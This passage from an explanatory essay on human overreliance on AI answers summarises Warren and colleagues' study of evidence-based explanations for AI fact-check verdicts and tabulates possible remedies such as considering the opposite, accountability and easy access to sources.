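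People who try hard still need something to check an answer against. In *Show me the evidence*, Greta Warren and colleagues asked 208 online workers to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, and half the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, people had up to five minutes to choose between using the verdict and doing more research, and everyone could open two documents the AI had relied on.

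One group saw explanations that used extracts from the documents to justify the verdict. For the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as was used to build it, the explanation quoted a passage saying that a windmill on a good site could do so within three years. Another group saw explanations of why the AI was more or less certain, also built on extracts. The third group saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

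| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| *d'* (calculated) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The explanations did not detectably change how often people used right or wrong verdicts, though with about 70 people per group, the study could have missed a small effect. People who saw explanations opened fewer documents, as one would expect if a clear explanation makes checking feel less necessary. They still distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones just as well, perhaps because the extracts helped them see where to look.

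Warren and colleagues credit access to the evidence, but every group had it, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it. Convenience probably matters too. All but three people opened at least one document, whereas people in an earlier study the researchers cite followed links to outside sources only 22–28% of the time.

The researchers warn that evidence that is cherry-picked or taken out of context could be highly persuasive. Their participants were fairly alert to it, but it would be harder to catch in longer documents. The researchers also told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable, so the study did not test invented evidence. Some participants trusted documents more because they contained statistics, even though the researchers had hidden where the documents came from.

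Access to evidence may help partly by making checking worth the effort. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. When checking takes as much effort as solving, people may be able to check but decide it isn't worth the trouble.

### Remedies that fit several causes

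| Remedy | Cause it best supports | What else could explain it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | Seeing only one side | More thought of any kind | Perhaps more right answers rejected |
| Accountability before taking a position | Seeing only one side | More effort | Time to write and discuss |
| Thinking before seeing the AI's answer | Having no opinion to compare | More effort, less anchoring | Delay, and more right answers rejected |
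| Paying for accuracy | Too little effort | General caution | Money |
| Evidence beside the answer | No means to check | Checking becomes worth the effort | Reading time |

Testing the remedies one at a time can't separate these explanations, because people may need two remedies at once. An experimenter could use eight groups to test every combination of extra time, an argument for the rival answer and easy access to the source. If an answer rests on invented quotations, extra time should do little for raters who can't open the source. If extra time helps raters who can open it, haste and lack of access are both part of the cause, and an experimenter who offered only extra time would have wrongly ruled out haste.
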